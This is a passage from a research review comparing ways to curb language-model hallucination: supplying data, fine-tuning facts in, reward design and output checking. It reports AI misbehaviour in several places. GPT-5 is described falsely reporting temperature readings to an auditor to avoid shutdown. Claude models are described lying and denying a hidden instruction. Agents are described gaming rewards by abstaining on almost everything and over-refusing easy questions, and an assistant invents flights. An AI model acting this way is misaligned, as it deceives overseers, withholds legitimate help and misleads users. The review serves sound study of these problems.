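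Outsiders have trouble comparing these results because developers often describe their tests in little detail. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card includes almost no information about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of items.

### When a travel agent's search fails

The most detailed log evidence comes from an assistant that finds flights bookable with loyalty points. Hoang, who works for the company that runs the assistant, compared two versions of it in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026). Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash and were tested on the same scripted conversations, with saved results from real searches.

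In the deployed version, the search results never enter the model's context. When a traveller asks for morning departures, the model turns the request into a filter, and ordinary software applies it and displays the rows. In the comparison version, the whole table goes into the context and the model retypes the relevant rows in every reply. Only the comparison version supplies the source data before the model writes, and only its logs are relevant to fabrication.

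Hoang checked every table that the comparison version produced against everything the model had received in that conversation. In 1,275 turns the context held some flight data, and in 1,245 of those the reply contained only flights that the system had delivered. In 5 of the other 30, the context held cash fares but not the points fares that the traveller wanted, and the model produced two-row tables of placeholder flights such as UA123. In a separate group of 31 turns, the context held no flights because the search had never run, and the model invented tables that averaged one or two rows. Hoang found no case in which the model received the right table and replaced it with an invented one.

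In the remaining 25 turns, the model had real rows but miscopied the flight codes. It dropped or recombined some flights in connecting itineraries, and elsewhere it got a single code wrong, for example changing BR62 to BR68. These errors clustered in large tables, and one run miscopied 24 of the 103 rows it displayed. A traveller would find them hard to spot, since the rest of the table was genuine and counting the rows would not reveal them.

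An invented table can also make later answers in a conversation wrong. In one run, the traveller wanted to fly from London to Rome, but the search never ran. When asked for options under 10,800 points, the model made up two flights, at 10,000 and 9,500 points, and spent the next five turns filtering and sorting them. It should have listed 27 flights, all at 7,500 points. In the deployed version, the traveller saw an empty table when a search failed.

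This part of the evidence is observational, since Hoang didn't choose which searches would fail, and it has a plausible confounder. The comparison version had to reply in a fixed format that included a list of flights. Hoang traces many of its failed searches to that format, which led the model to fill in the form instead of calling the search. The format may well have also encouraged it to invent flights for the list. Faulty worked examples in the prompt contributed too, by teaching the model to answer without searching. After Hoang fixed the prompt, the model still invented flights in 19 turns with an empty context, so bad instructions can't fully explain the invented flights.

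Showing only real flights is also much easier than showing the right ones. Hoang scored 339 turns in each version and counted a turn as correct only if every row and field was right. The comparison version got 45.7% of turns right and the deployed version 92.3%. Partial credit narrows the gap to 82.7% against 98.2%, which suggests that many of the failed turns were nearly right, though a nearly right list can still leave out the best flight.

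Hoang tested the effect of table length by cutting the same table to different lengths and asking the same question each time. The comparison version was right in 83% of runs with 5 rows, 44% with 25 rows and 6% with 100 rows. The deployed version was right every time. Errors typically occurred because the model cut its list short. In one conversation it displayed 55 of 74 flights, then filtered only those 55 for the next request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, made no errors up to 25 rows but was right only half the time with 198 rows.

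Delivering data therefore nearly eliminated invention in this system, but the model copied the data less reliably as the table grew. If the reader wants the rows themselves, it's better to have software display them and let the model do only the interpreting. In the deployed version, 22 of the 26 failures came from misreading the request and applying the wrong filter, so the flights displayed were still real. Having software display the rows doesn't help with a written summary, where the model has to put the figures into sentences itself.

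### Copying, or a habit of answering

None of these experiments varied the reward a model received in training, so they cannot distinguish the incentive account from plain conditioning. Plain conditioning is enough to explain the results where the data was present.

Some of the behaviour without data also looks like continuation of the prompt. Instructions full of references to tools led to fake tool calls, while a prompt that didn't mention tools led to none. A small pilot by Hoang, covering one route and one model, also suggests this. When the conversation already contained a reply in which the model presented a table of flights, the model answered the next request in the same style without consulting the data in all five runs, despite a strongly worded instruction not to. When the conversation contained an earlier tool call instead, the model used the tool in all five runs.

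Yang and colleagues attribute the fabrication that remained after they removed the pressure from their prompt partly to training that rewards a model for finishing and treats stopping as failure. That's plausible, but they changed only the prompt, not the training. A model trained only to predict text might also fill an empty table, since documents with a heading for sensor readings usually go on to give some.

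The differences between models are harder to explain by continuation alone. Given the same kind of request for a tool that wasn't there, the earlier Claude models invented something far more often than Mythos Preview did. Better text prediction wouldn't obviously reduce fake tool calls, so a change in later training is the likelier cause. Anthropic presumably changed many other things between those models, though, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which changes mattered.

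## The case for training the facts into the model

The main attraction of knowledge fine-tuning is that the model can state a fact it has learned even when the search fails or the file is empty. Like supplying the source, fine-tuning raises p, the chance that the model's answer is right.

Training avoids some weaknesses of retrieval. Besides the trouble with split documents and long contexts, the best few matches may not cover everything a question needs, as *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it faithfully.

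A trained model might also connect facts that no search would fetch together. Suppose margins fell because a supplier raised its prices after a factory fire, and the price rise and the fire appear in separate documents that don't mention each other. Retrieval has to find both documents, whereas a model that had learned both facts could, in principle, link them itself. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* and add that simple retrieval does poorly on complex or indirect questions.

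### From documents to weights

The most direct method is to train the model on questions paired with their answers. Someone has to write the pairs, so a developer may prefer to continue pretraining on the source documents. Either method can use fairly few computing resources. A technique called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which cuts the number of trainable values by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

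Training a model on the raw documents teaches it little. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, and the model became worse at answering questions about them. They suggest that the narrow training text damaged the model's general abilities, and that the model saw each fact in too few forms. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

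Results were much better when GPT-4 rewrote the collection first. It listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote new texts about how pairs and triples of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) into 455 million. Training on the new text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%.

The rewriting is meant to add no new facts, so Yang, Band and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. They treat a document as a set of links between things and assume that a language model trained on it memorizes only the stated links. If a filing says that A owns B and, elsewhere, that B supplies C, the language model learns those two links but not the one between A and C. The rewritten text states that link. As the synthetic text grows, accuracy rises more and more slowly, because more of the new passages repeat links the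 language model has already learned. Accuracy levels off once it knows every link that can be deduced from the documents.

This explanation somewhat weakens the argument about combining facts, since the rewriter did much of the combining before training. The trained model does seem to do some of it, since it could compare a journalist's articles on dentistry and on a film even though no synthetic text discussed both. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that models handle reversed statements and syllogisms substantially better when the facts are in the context than when they learned them through fine-tuning.

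Later methods mostly change how the text is rewritten. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts to produce text such as case studies, discussions between two readers and a teacher's explanation. Lin and colleagues have the model devise its own ways to study each document, such as putting historical events on a timeline.

### Does the model use what it learned?

A model might repeat an implanted fact when asked about it and ignore it the rest of the time. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated it as true, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

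One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which would need a default temperature, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Models with implanted facts generally used them in such tasks, as did models that had only read the false fact in their prompt.

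The trained models mostly kept asserting the fact when challenged, while the prompted models often stopped. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. The trained models were less consistent about facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

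An analyst mainly needs the model to use the revenue figure, and supplying it in the prompt seems to be enough for that. The prompted models were also defending claims that contradicted their training, so they were arguably right to give them up. A genuine figure for a recent quarter wouldn't usually contradict a model's training.

### Direct comparisons with retrieval

Early comparisons heavily favored retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after their models' training ended. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly unaided, 50.4% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text, and 87.5% when it could retrieve that text. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.8%, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. This suggested the approach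 taken by the synthetic-document methods.

Those methods have since narrowed the gap, and in some tests closed it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that question-and-answer training did much better than retrieval on questions that require combining several facts about events in 2024. The table shows the share of correct answers in each comparison. "Search" means a retrieval system chose the passages, and "given" means the researchers supplied the right document.

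| Study | Material and model | No help | Trained | Source in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | 2023 events, Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% (search) |
| Yang, Band and colleagues | Articles and books, Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% (search) |
| Lin and colleagues | Obscure Wikipedia facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% (given) |
| Lin and colleagues | Company filings, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% (given) |
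| Yang, Song and colleagues | 2024 events, Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 81.3% | 65.4% (search) |
| Tang, Wang and colleagues | 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% (given) |

The large win for training in the fifth row overstates its advantage over retrieval. Yang, Song and colleagues used different models to write the training and test questions, but both models worked from the same short passages, so the training data may have contained many of the test answers. Training also taught the model the multiple-choice format, whereas the retrieval system saw only three examples of it. A fairer comparison would give the retrieval system the same practice. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on the event articles alone, it scored 32.0%.

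The ties deserve more weight, but they depend on a model that is poor at using documents. Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction training, got only 65.9% of the obscure facts right when given the correct document, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 90.6% right with the same documents. All the models in the table are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model would probably gain more from having the source.

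The fourth row matters most for the analyst. A model trained on company filings did much worse than one that could read them, even on questions that mainly required finding a stated figure (66.2% against 84.7%).

None of these tests deducted points for wrong answers, so they measure p but not what a model does when it hasn't learned the fact. If a model had a 66% chance of being right on every question, answering would score better than abstaining only if the error penalty were below about 2. If the chance were 90.6%, as for the stronger reader, the limit would be nearly 10.

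### Why new facts can teach a model to guess

Training on new facts can also make a model less reliable about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 a large set of questions, repeating each one many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

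The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Accuracy is in percent, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best when training stopped early. Once it had memorized the whole training set, it correctly answered 55.8% of them.

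The likely reason is that such examples teach a model to answer even when it is unsure. Each one pairs a question that the model can't answer from memory with a specific answer, and training pushes the model to produce that answer, much like giving it credit for a lucky guess. The fact is arbitrary, so learning it doesn't help with other questions, but the habit of answering without knowledge carries over to them. Gekhman and colleagues found the same damage on types of question that the training never touched. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training data, so labelling the unknown facts "I don't know" largely prevents the damage.

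Stopping early also avoids the harm, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts, which defeats the purpose.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked inside models to find why training on new facts causes hallucinations. They trained small models on invented biographies and controlled which facts were new. When every fact of one type was new, such as every person's university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A few new facts did much less damage when the training also included known facts of the same type. The models had come to attend less to the person's name and more to the wording around it. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored attention to the name and removed much of the damage.

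So the harm isn't inevitable, and larger-scale work supports this. Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The model improved on all three factual tests they report, including two with more ordinary questions.

Partly learned facts remain a problem. When asked who won a certain award in 2010, one intermediate model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The error is especially hard to spot because the answer came from the right document.

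### Upkeep and cost per answer

Supplied data is much easier to update, since an operator only has to replace the document. A fine-tuned model's knowledge stays frozen after its last update (*Large Language Models for Social Networks*, 2024), so each new quarter would require more synthetic text and training. The durability that Slocum and colleagues measured could then be a drawback, because the model may retain the old figure alongside the new one.

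Facts are also harder to remove from the weights, because they aren't stored in a single place, whereas deleting a file from a collection stops the system from supplying it. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the name Parametric RAG for a hybrid that keeps a separate set of weight changes for each document. An operator could discard one set, but the system would again need to search.

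A reader can check an answer against a supplied passage, though this doesn't prove that the model used the passage. If the model answers from its training instead, the reader has no such passage, and any citation the model writes is also recalled from training and may be wrong.

When the data is private, a retrieval system can limit each search to the files that the employee is allowed to open, while facts trained into a shared model are potentially available to everyone who uses it. But training has an advantage when one team owns both the model and the data, because no one then has to send confidential files with every request.

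Training can teach rare facts. Plain repetition of the documents gave 16% accuracy on the obscure Wikipedia questions, and Lin and colleagues raised this to 66%. But someone has to choose the documents in advance, and accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when the researchers added more documents, up to 16 times as many. They recovered it with a higher learning rate and far more ordinary text, which takes far more computing.

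The best argument for training is that each answer then takes less time and computation. Retrieval adds a search and a longer input to every question, whereas a trained model reads only the question. Whether that saving outweighs the computation used in training depends on how many questions people ask. Tang, Wang and colleagues generated 120 million tokens from passages of about 150 tokens each, which totalled about 30,000 tokens. A retrieval system that inserted five such passages per question would have to answer 160,000 questions to read as many tokens. The real threshold is probably higher, because generating a token usually takes more computation than reading one, and the model then has to train on the generated tokens. A popular medical reference might well get that many questions, but one company's quarterly results probably wouldn't before the next results came out.

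Developers can also combine training with retrieval, on the theory that a model that knows a subject reads its sources better, but the evidence is mixed. In Yang, Band and colleagues' test, the trained model scored 62.6% with retrieval and the original scored 60.4%. Ovadia and colleagues found the reverse on recent events, where even the better of two kinds of training lowered Mistral's score with retrieval from 87.5% to 83.0%. Richer training text may explain the difference.

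Trained knowledge could also help a model judge a source, for example by helping it detect a revenue figure that is ten times too large. This is plausible, but these comparisons used genuine documents, so they don't show whether a trained model would catch a false document or wrongly reject a true one that conflicts with its memory.

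## The case for changing what is rewarded

Supplying the source doesn't change the scoring, which still rewards guessing whenever search fails. Kalai and colleagues raise this objection, and better search can't fully answer it because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

Search agents trained to maximize correct answers behave much as this objection predicts. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to search Wikipedia in several rounds and answer questions that require combining several facts. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0. The trained agent got 55.2% of questions right, abstained on 1.2%, and got the other 43.6% wrong.

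Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, though, "I don't know" could well score lower (3 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 10, for being unhelpful) than a reply with factual errors (5 or 6). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse when developers also train on such a benchmark, because the habit of answering carries over to tasks where the model should decline.

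### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, prompts that state how errors and abstentions are scored. They would add these rubrics to the tests developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. They then examined whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces errors.

The method was a simple consistency check. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

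| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

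When the prompt didn't state the rule, the check cut errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a team that ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score.

However, the accuracy gains with a stated rule come from a different procedure. The prompt in that condition told the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps slightly, not that abstaining can raise accuracy. The check also improved the net score when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so much of the benefit comes from penalizing errors.

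Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can make one model suit both kinds of scoring. Without the check, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini had looked worse than o4-mini on plain accuracy because it abstained so often, but it also improved when told to guess, from 16.0% to 21.8% correct, while o4-mini stayed at about 20%. A team using open rubrics would have picked the more careful model without giving up any accuracy.

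The four larger models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold. An analyst who asks for a summary doesn't say how many points to deduct for a false revenue figure. Open rubrics would mainly help that analyst by changing which models developers build and release, an effect this experiment couldn't test because it didn't train any models.

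### Three rewards instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward used in training. Their method builds on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question and a grader scores each one. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

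The usual reward has two values, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose the model writes four replies, two with invented answers and two that say "I don't know". All four earn −1, so each reward equals the mean and each reply has an advantage of zero. The model learns nothing from this group about whether admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer. If one reply is correct, training makes the abstentions and the invented answers less likely by the same amount. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, this reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero.

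TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For a group of two abstentions and two wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Training therefore favours abstaining. If the group instead has three correct answers and one abstention, the mean is 0.75 and the abstention has an advantage of about −1.7. Training then favours answering, since the model can evidently answer the question correctly.

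These rewards amount to an error penalty of 1, so the confidence threshold is 0.5. When Wei and colleagues raised the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5, hallucination on one benchmark fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, while abstention rose from 15.4% to 33.7%. A reward of 0 gave the highest net score, as expected, since TruthRL trains for that score. If each error subtracted 3 points, a reward of 0.5 would have scored slightly better than a reward of 0.

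### The same training with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues ran their comparison with and without retrieved documents, so readers can compare the effect of changing the reward with the effect of supplying data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on it and three others.

The TruthRL paper compares its method with six other kinds of training. Plain fine-tuning trains the model on the reference answers. R-Tuning does the same, but first changes the reference answer to "I don't know" for questions the model gets wrong in all 256 attempts. RFT trains the model on its own reasoning, using examples that end in the correct answer or, for the questions it always got wrong, in an abstention. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLKF is a version whose preferences account for the limits of the model's knowledge.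 The sixth is reinforcement learning with the two-valued reward. Each cell in the table gives the average percentage of correct answers, then of hallucinations. The remaining replies are abstentions.

| Training | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, no retrieval | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 | 41.1 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 78.7 | 40.9 / 59.1 |
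| RFT | 31.7 / 56.8 | 37.7 / 53.5 | 23.8 / 48.4 | 41.1 / 30.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 35.6 |
| RLHF | 20.7 / 57.8 | 42.9 / 49.6 | 21.8 / 62.5 | 41.8 / 45.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 / 34.7 | 37.0 / 35.4 | 16.5 / 39.1 | 31.3 / 18.7 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

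For Llama, retrieval alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points but left hallucination at about 54%. The documents made the model answer more often, with abstention falling from 14.8% to 8.2%, but its answers were not much more likely to be right. The effect was worst on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. Retrieval raised accuracy on that dataset from 10.5% to 12.5% and hallucination from 64.7% to 73.0%.

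TruthRL alone cut Llama's hallucination rate from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Adding retrieval raised accuracy to 44.4% and lowered the hallucination rate to 18.8%. So the reward prevented most of the false answers, and retrieval supplied the extra correct ones.

Retrieval did better with Qwen. On its own, it cut hallucination from 61.4% to 46.5% and raised accuracy from 22.7% to 38.6%. TruthRL alone cut hallucination much further, to 12.9%, but also lowered accuracy to 18.6%. With both, Qwen was about as accurate as with retrieval alone and hallucinated less than a third as often.

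Which remedy is better on its own depends on the penalty for an error. Retrieval alone scores higher than TruthRL alone if the penalty is below about 0.2 for Llama or about 0.6 for Qwen. A false revenue figure in an analyst's report surely deserves a larger penalty than that, which favours changing the reward if the analyst can have only one remedy.

That conclusion depends on retrieval working as poorly as it did here, where untrained models answered fewer than 40% of questions correctly when given the documents. Part of the problem was reading the documents rather than finding them. Training with the two-valued reward raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% with the same documents, so they must have contained many answers that the untrained model missed. Retrieval would look much better with a model that reads documents well, or with a record inserted directly from a database.

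Even perfect reading wouldn't help with questions that the documents don't answer. Wei and colleagues picked out the CRAG questions that almost no method got right. Llama trained with the two-valued reward hallucinated on nearly all of them, even with retrieval, while TruthRL abstained on 84.5% and hallucinated on 15.5%.

### Using the source to score the answer

Source data can also improve a model's answers without entering its context. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave the documents to the grader during training instead of to the model, a method they call *Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward*.

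The training requests came from real chatbot users, and up to ten relevant web pages were saved for each request. During training, the model answers from memory. The system then finds the passages in the saved pages that best match the answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The whole answer earns a reward of 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any.

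An abstention contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average (if the checker catches every error). Since p is at most 1, this reward alone would never favour answering over abstaining. The model keeps answering because training also penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model learned to earn its reward with very short, uninformative replies.

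With a suitable penalty, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the model was mostly leaving out false claims.

Chen and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of claims that the evidence supports. Both reduced hallucination, but a model can raise the share-based reward by adding true claims that are trivial or irrelevant. With that reward, the model's score on a test of general chat quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with a fall to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

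The method checks only for contradictions, so a made-up claim still earns full reward if the saved pages don't mention it. This could be teaching the model to make up obscure details rather than get well-documented facts wrong, although the PopQA results suggest that it mostly learned to abstain.

Unlike retrieval, this method needs the documents only during training. But the model learns about their contents only from which of its own answers they contradict.

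### Misreporting data that is present

Supplying data can't help if the model reads the right figure and reports a different one. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, describes a test for this. GPT-5 had one tool for taking measurements, such as a refrigerator's temperature, and another for reporting them to an auditor. It had an incentive to report a false reading, which would keep regulators from shutting down the organization it worked for.

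GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when the prompt only gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. It usually stood by the false value when the auditor asked again. In one run, it invented a backup refrigerator and reported a temperature for it. With the same two prompts, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave false values in 0% and 1% of runs, and a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful did so in 93% and 99%.

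The two versions of GPT-5 had the same tools and prompts, so the difference between 3% and 93% must come from their training. This is strong evidence that training affects honesty even when the model has all the data it needs. The rates may differ in ordinary use, because Apollo Research designed the prompts to create a conflict. In 48% of samples across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 also reasoned about how its work would be graded.

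Training can also make models more honest about what they already know. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied five situations in which Claude models make statements they appear to know are false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a question about capturing Wi-Fi credentials correctly when the prompt describes defensive work, but incorrectly when the user wants to steal a neighbour's password. In another, a model follows a coded instruction in its prompt and then denies knowing of it.

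The researchers fine-tuned the models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception. None of the examples came from the five test situations. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The training contained no answers to the test questions, so new facts can't explain the improvement.

This training used worked examples rather than rewards, so it is better evidence for changing a model's habits than for using any particular reward. In three of the five situations, the researchers had first trained the model to lie or conceal something. Undoing a recently trained habit may be easier or harder than changing one that developed by itself.

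### Missing facts and excessive caution

Training a model to abstain doesn't give it the facts it lacks. Chen and colleagues checked this by telling their trained model to guess every answer on PopQA. It got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

Rewards can, however, help a model use what it already knows. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a two-valued reward and no documents, and its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. The model also improved on biomedical questions, which were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes produces, so the model probably knew many of these facts but recalled them unreliably. It would almost never produce the correct revenue figure for a quarter that ended after its training, so this kind of training couldn't help with such questions.

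Scoring also requires an answer key, which may be wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Training on a wrong key rewards the model for a false answer.

Excessive caution is the more serious practical problem, and it is clearest with R-Tuning. When Gao and colleagues used this method to train Llama on Natural Questions and then tested it on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, it abstained on 87.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect on school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model seems to have learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question, including ones it could easily answer.

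TruthRL's reward can cause a milder version of this. When Gao and colleagues used it to train Llama, accuracy on the biomedical questions fell from 55.8% to 39.0%. They attribute the drop to what they call the *abstention trap*. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups favours abstaining. In their worst run, the model soon abstained on every question, so all its replies earned the same reward and it stopped learning. Wei and colleagues' own Llama model kept nearly all its accuracy, so the drop seems to depend on the training data and settings.

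Zhang and colleagues saw an even more abrupt collapse in their search agents. They trained one agent without first showing it examples of good searches and gave it 0.05 points for abstaining, and it abstained on 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, the same kind of agent got 49.3% right, so answering would have earned it far more. But abstaining is much easier to learn than searching well, and the agent apparently learned to collect a certain 0.05 points before it had learned how to earn 1 point for a correct answer.

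Newer methods avoid much of this excessive caution by adjusting the reward to what the model can do. Gao and colleagues' method penalizes an abstention as heavily as an error if any reply in the group is correct, and rewards it only if none is. After this training, Llama answered 57.7% of the biomedical questions correctly, slightly more than before, and its errors fell from 43.9% to 9.5%. Zhang and colleagues give a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model had often answered correctly before. For agents that had first seen good searches, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.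 Excessive caution therefore probably results from how developers set the reward, and is not an unavoidable effect of rewarding abstention.

A harder problem is that the developer must choose one balance between errors and abstentions for all users. Someone brainstorming product names can tolerate far more errors than the analyst. Ideally, the user would state the threshold for answering and the model would follow it, but Moon found this hard to train. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but its choices of which questions to answer often differed from those of the rule it had learned from.

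Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. He used software to prompt the model to judge whether its answer was correct, convert the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and withhold any answer whose probability fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold could therefore never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method scored better than telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". But at a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than that instruction when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on another.

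## The case for checking the answer after it is written

Changing the reward requires access to the model's training, but checking an answer after it is written requires only the finished text. Checking therefore works on any model, including one that a firm rents and cannot alter. It can also catch errors that remain after the model is given source data. Supplying a filing makes a false revenue figure less likely, but a checker can find one that still appears in a summary and stop it from reaching the analyst.

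Models still make plenty of errors for a checker to find when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models hallucinate when summarizing a supplied document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. The paper also cites a public database of 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect material. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court proposed requiring a human to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A court doesn't control how a lawyer's model was trained or prompted, so checking the output is the obvious requirement.

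### Drafting first and searching afterwards

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the steps that many later checkers follow, though its models are long obsolete. The method starts with a draft that a model has written from memory. In one example, the draft dated the first showing of *Millie Inbetween*, a British television comedy, to 24 February 2014.

Google's PaLM model turned the draft into questions, such as when the series premiered and on which channel. It did this three times to cover more of the text. The system searched the web for each question and kept the most relevant four-sentence passage. PaLM then compared the answer implied by the draft with the one implied by the passage. If they disagreed, it changed as few words of the draft as possible, such as correcting the date to 1 October 2014. The system rejected very large edits and attached up to five passages so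 that a reader could check the result.

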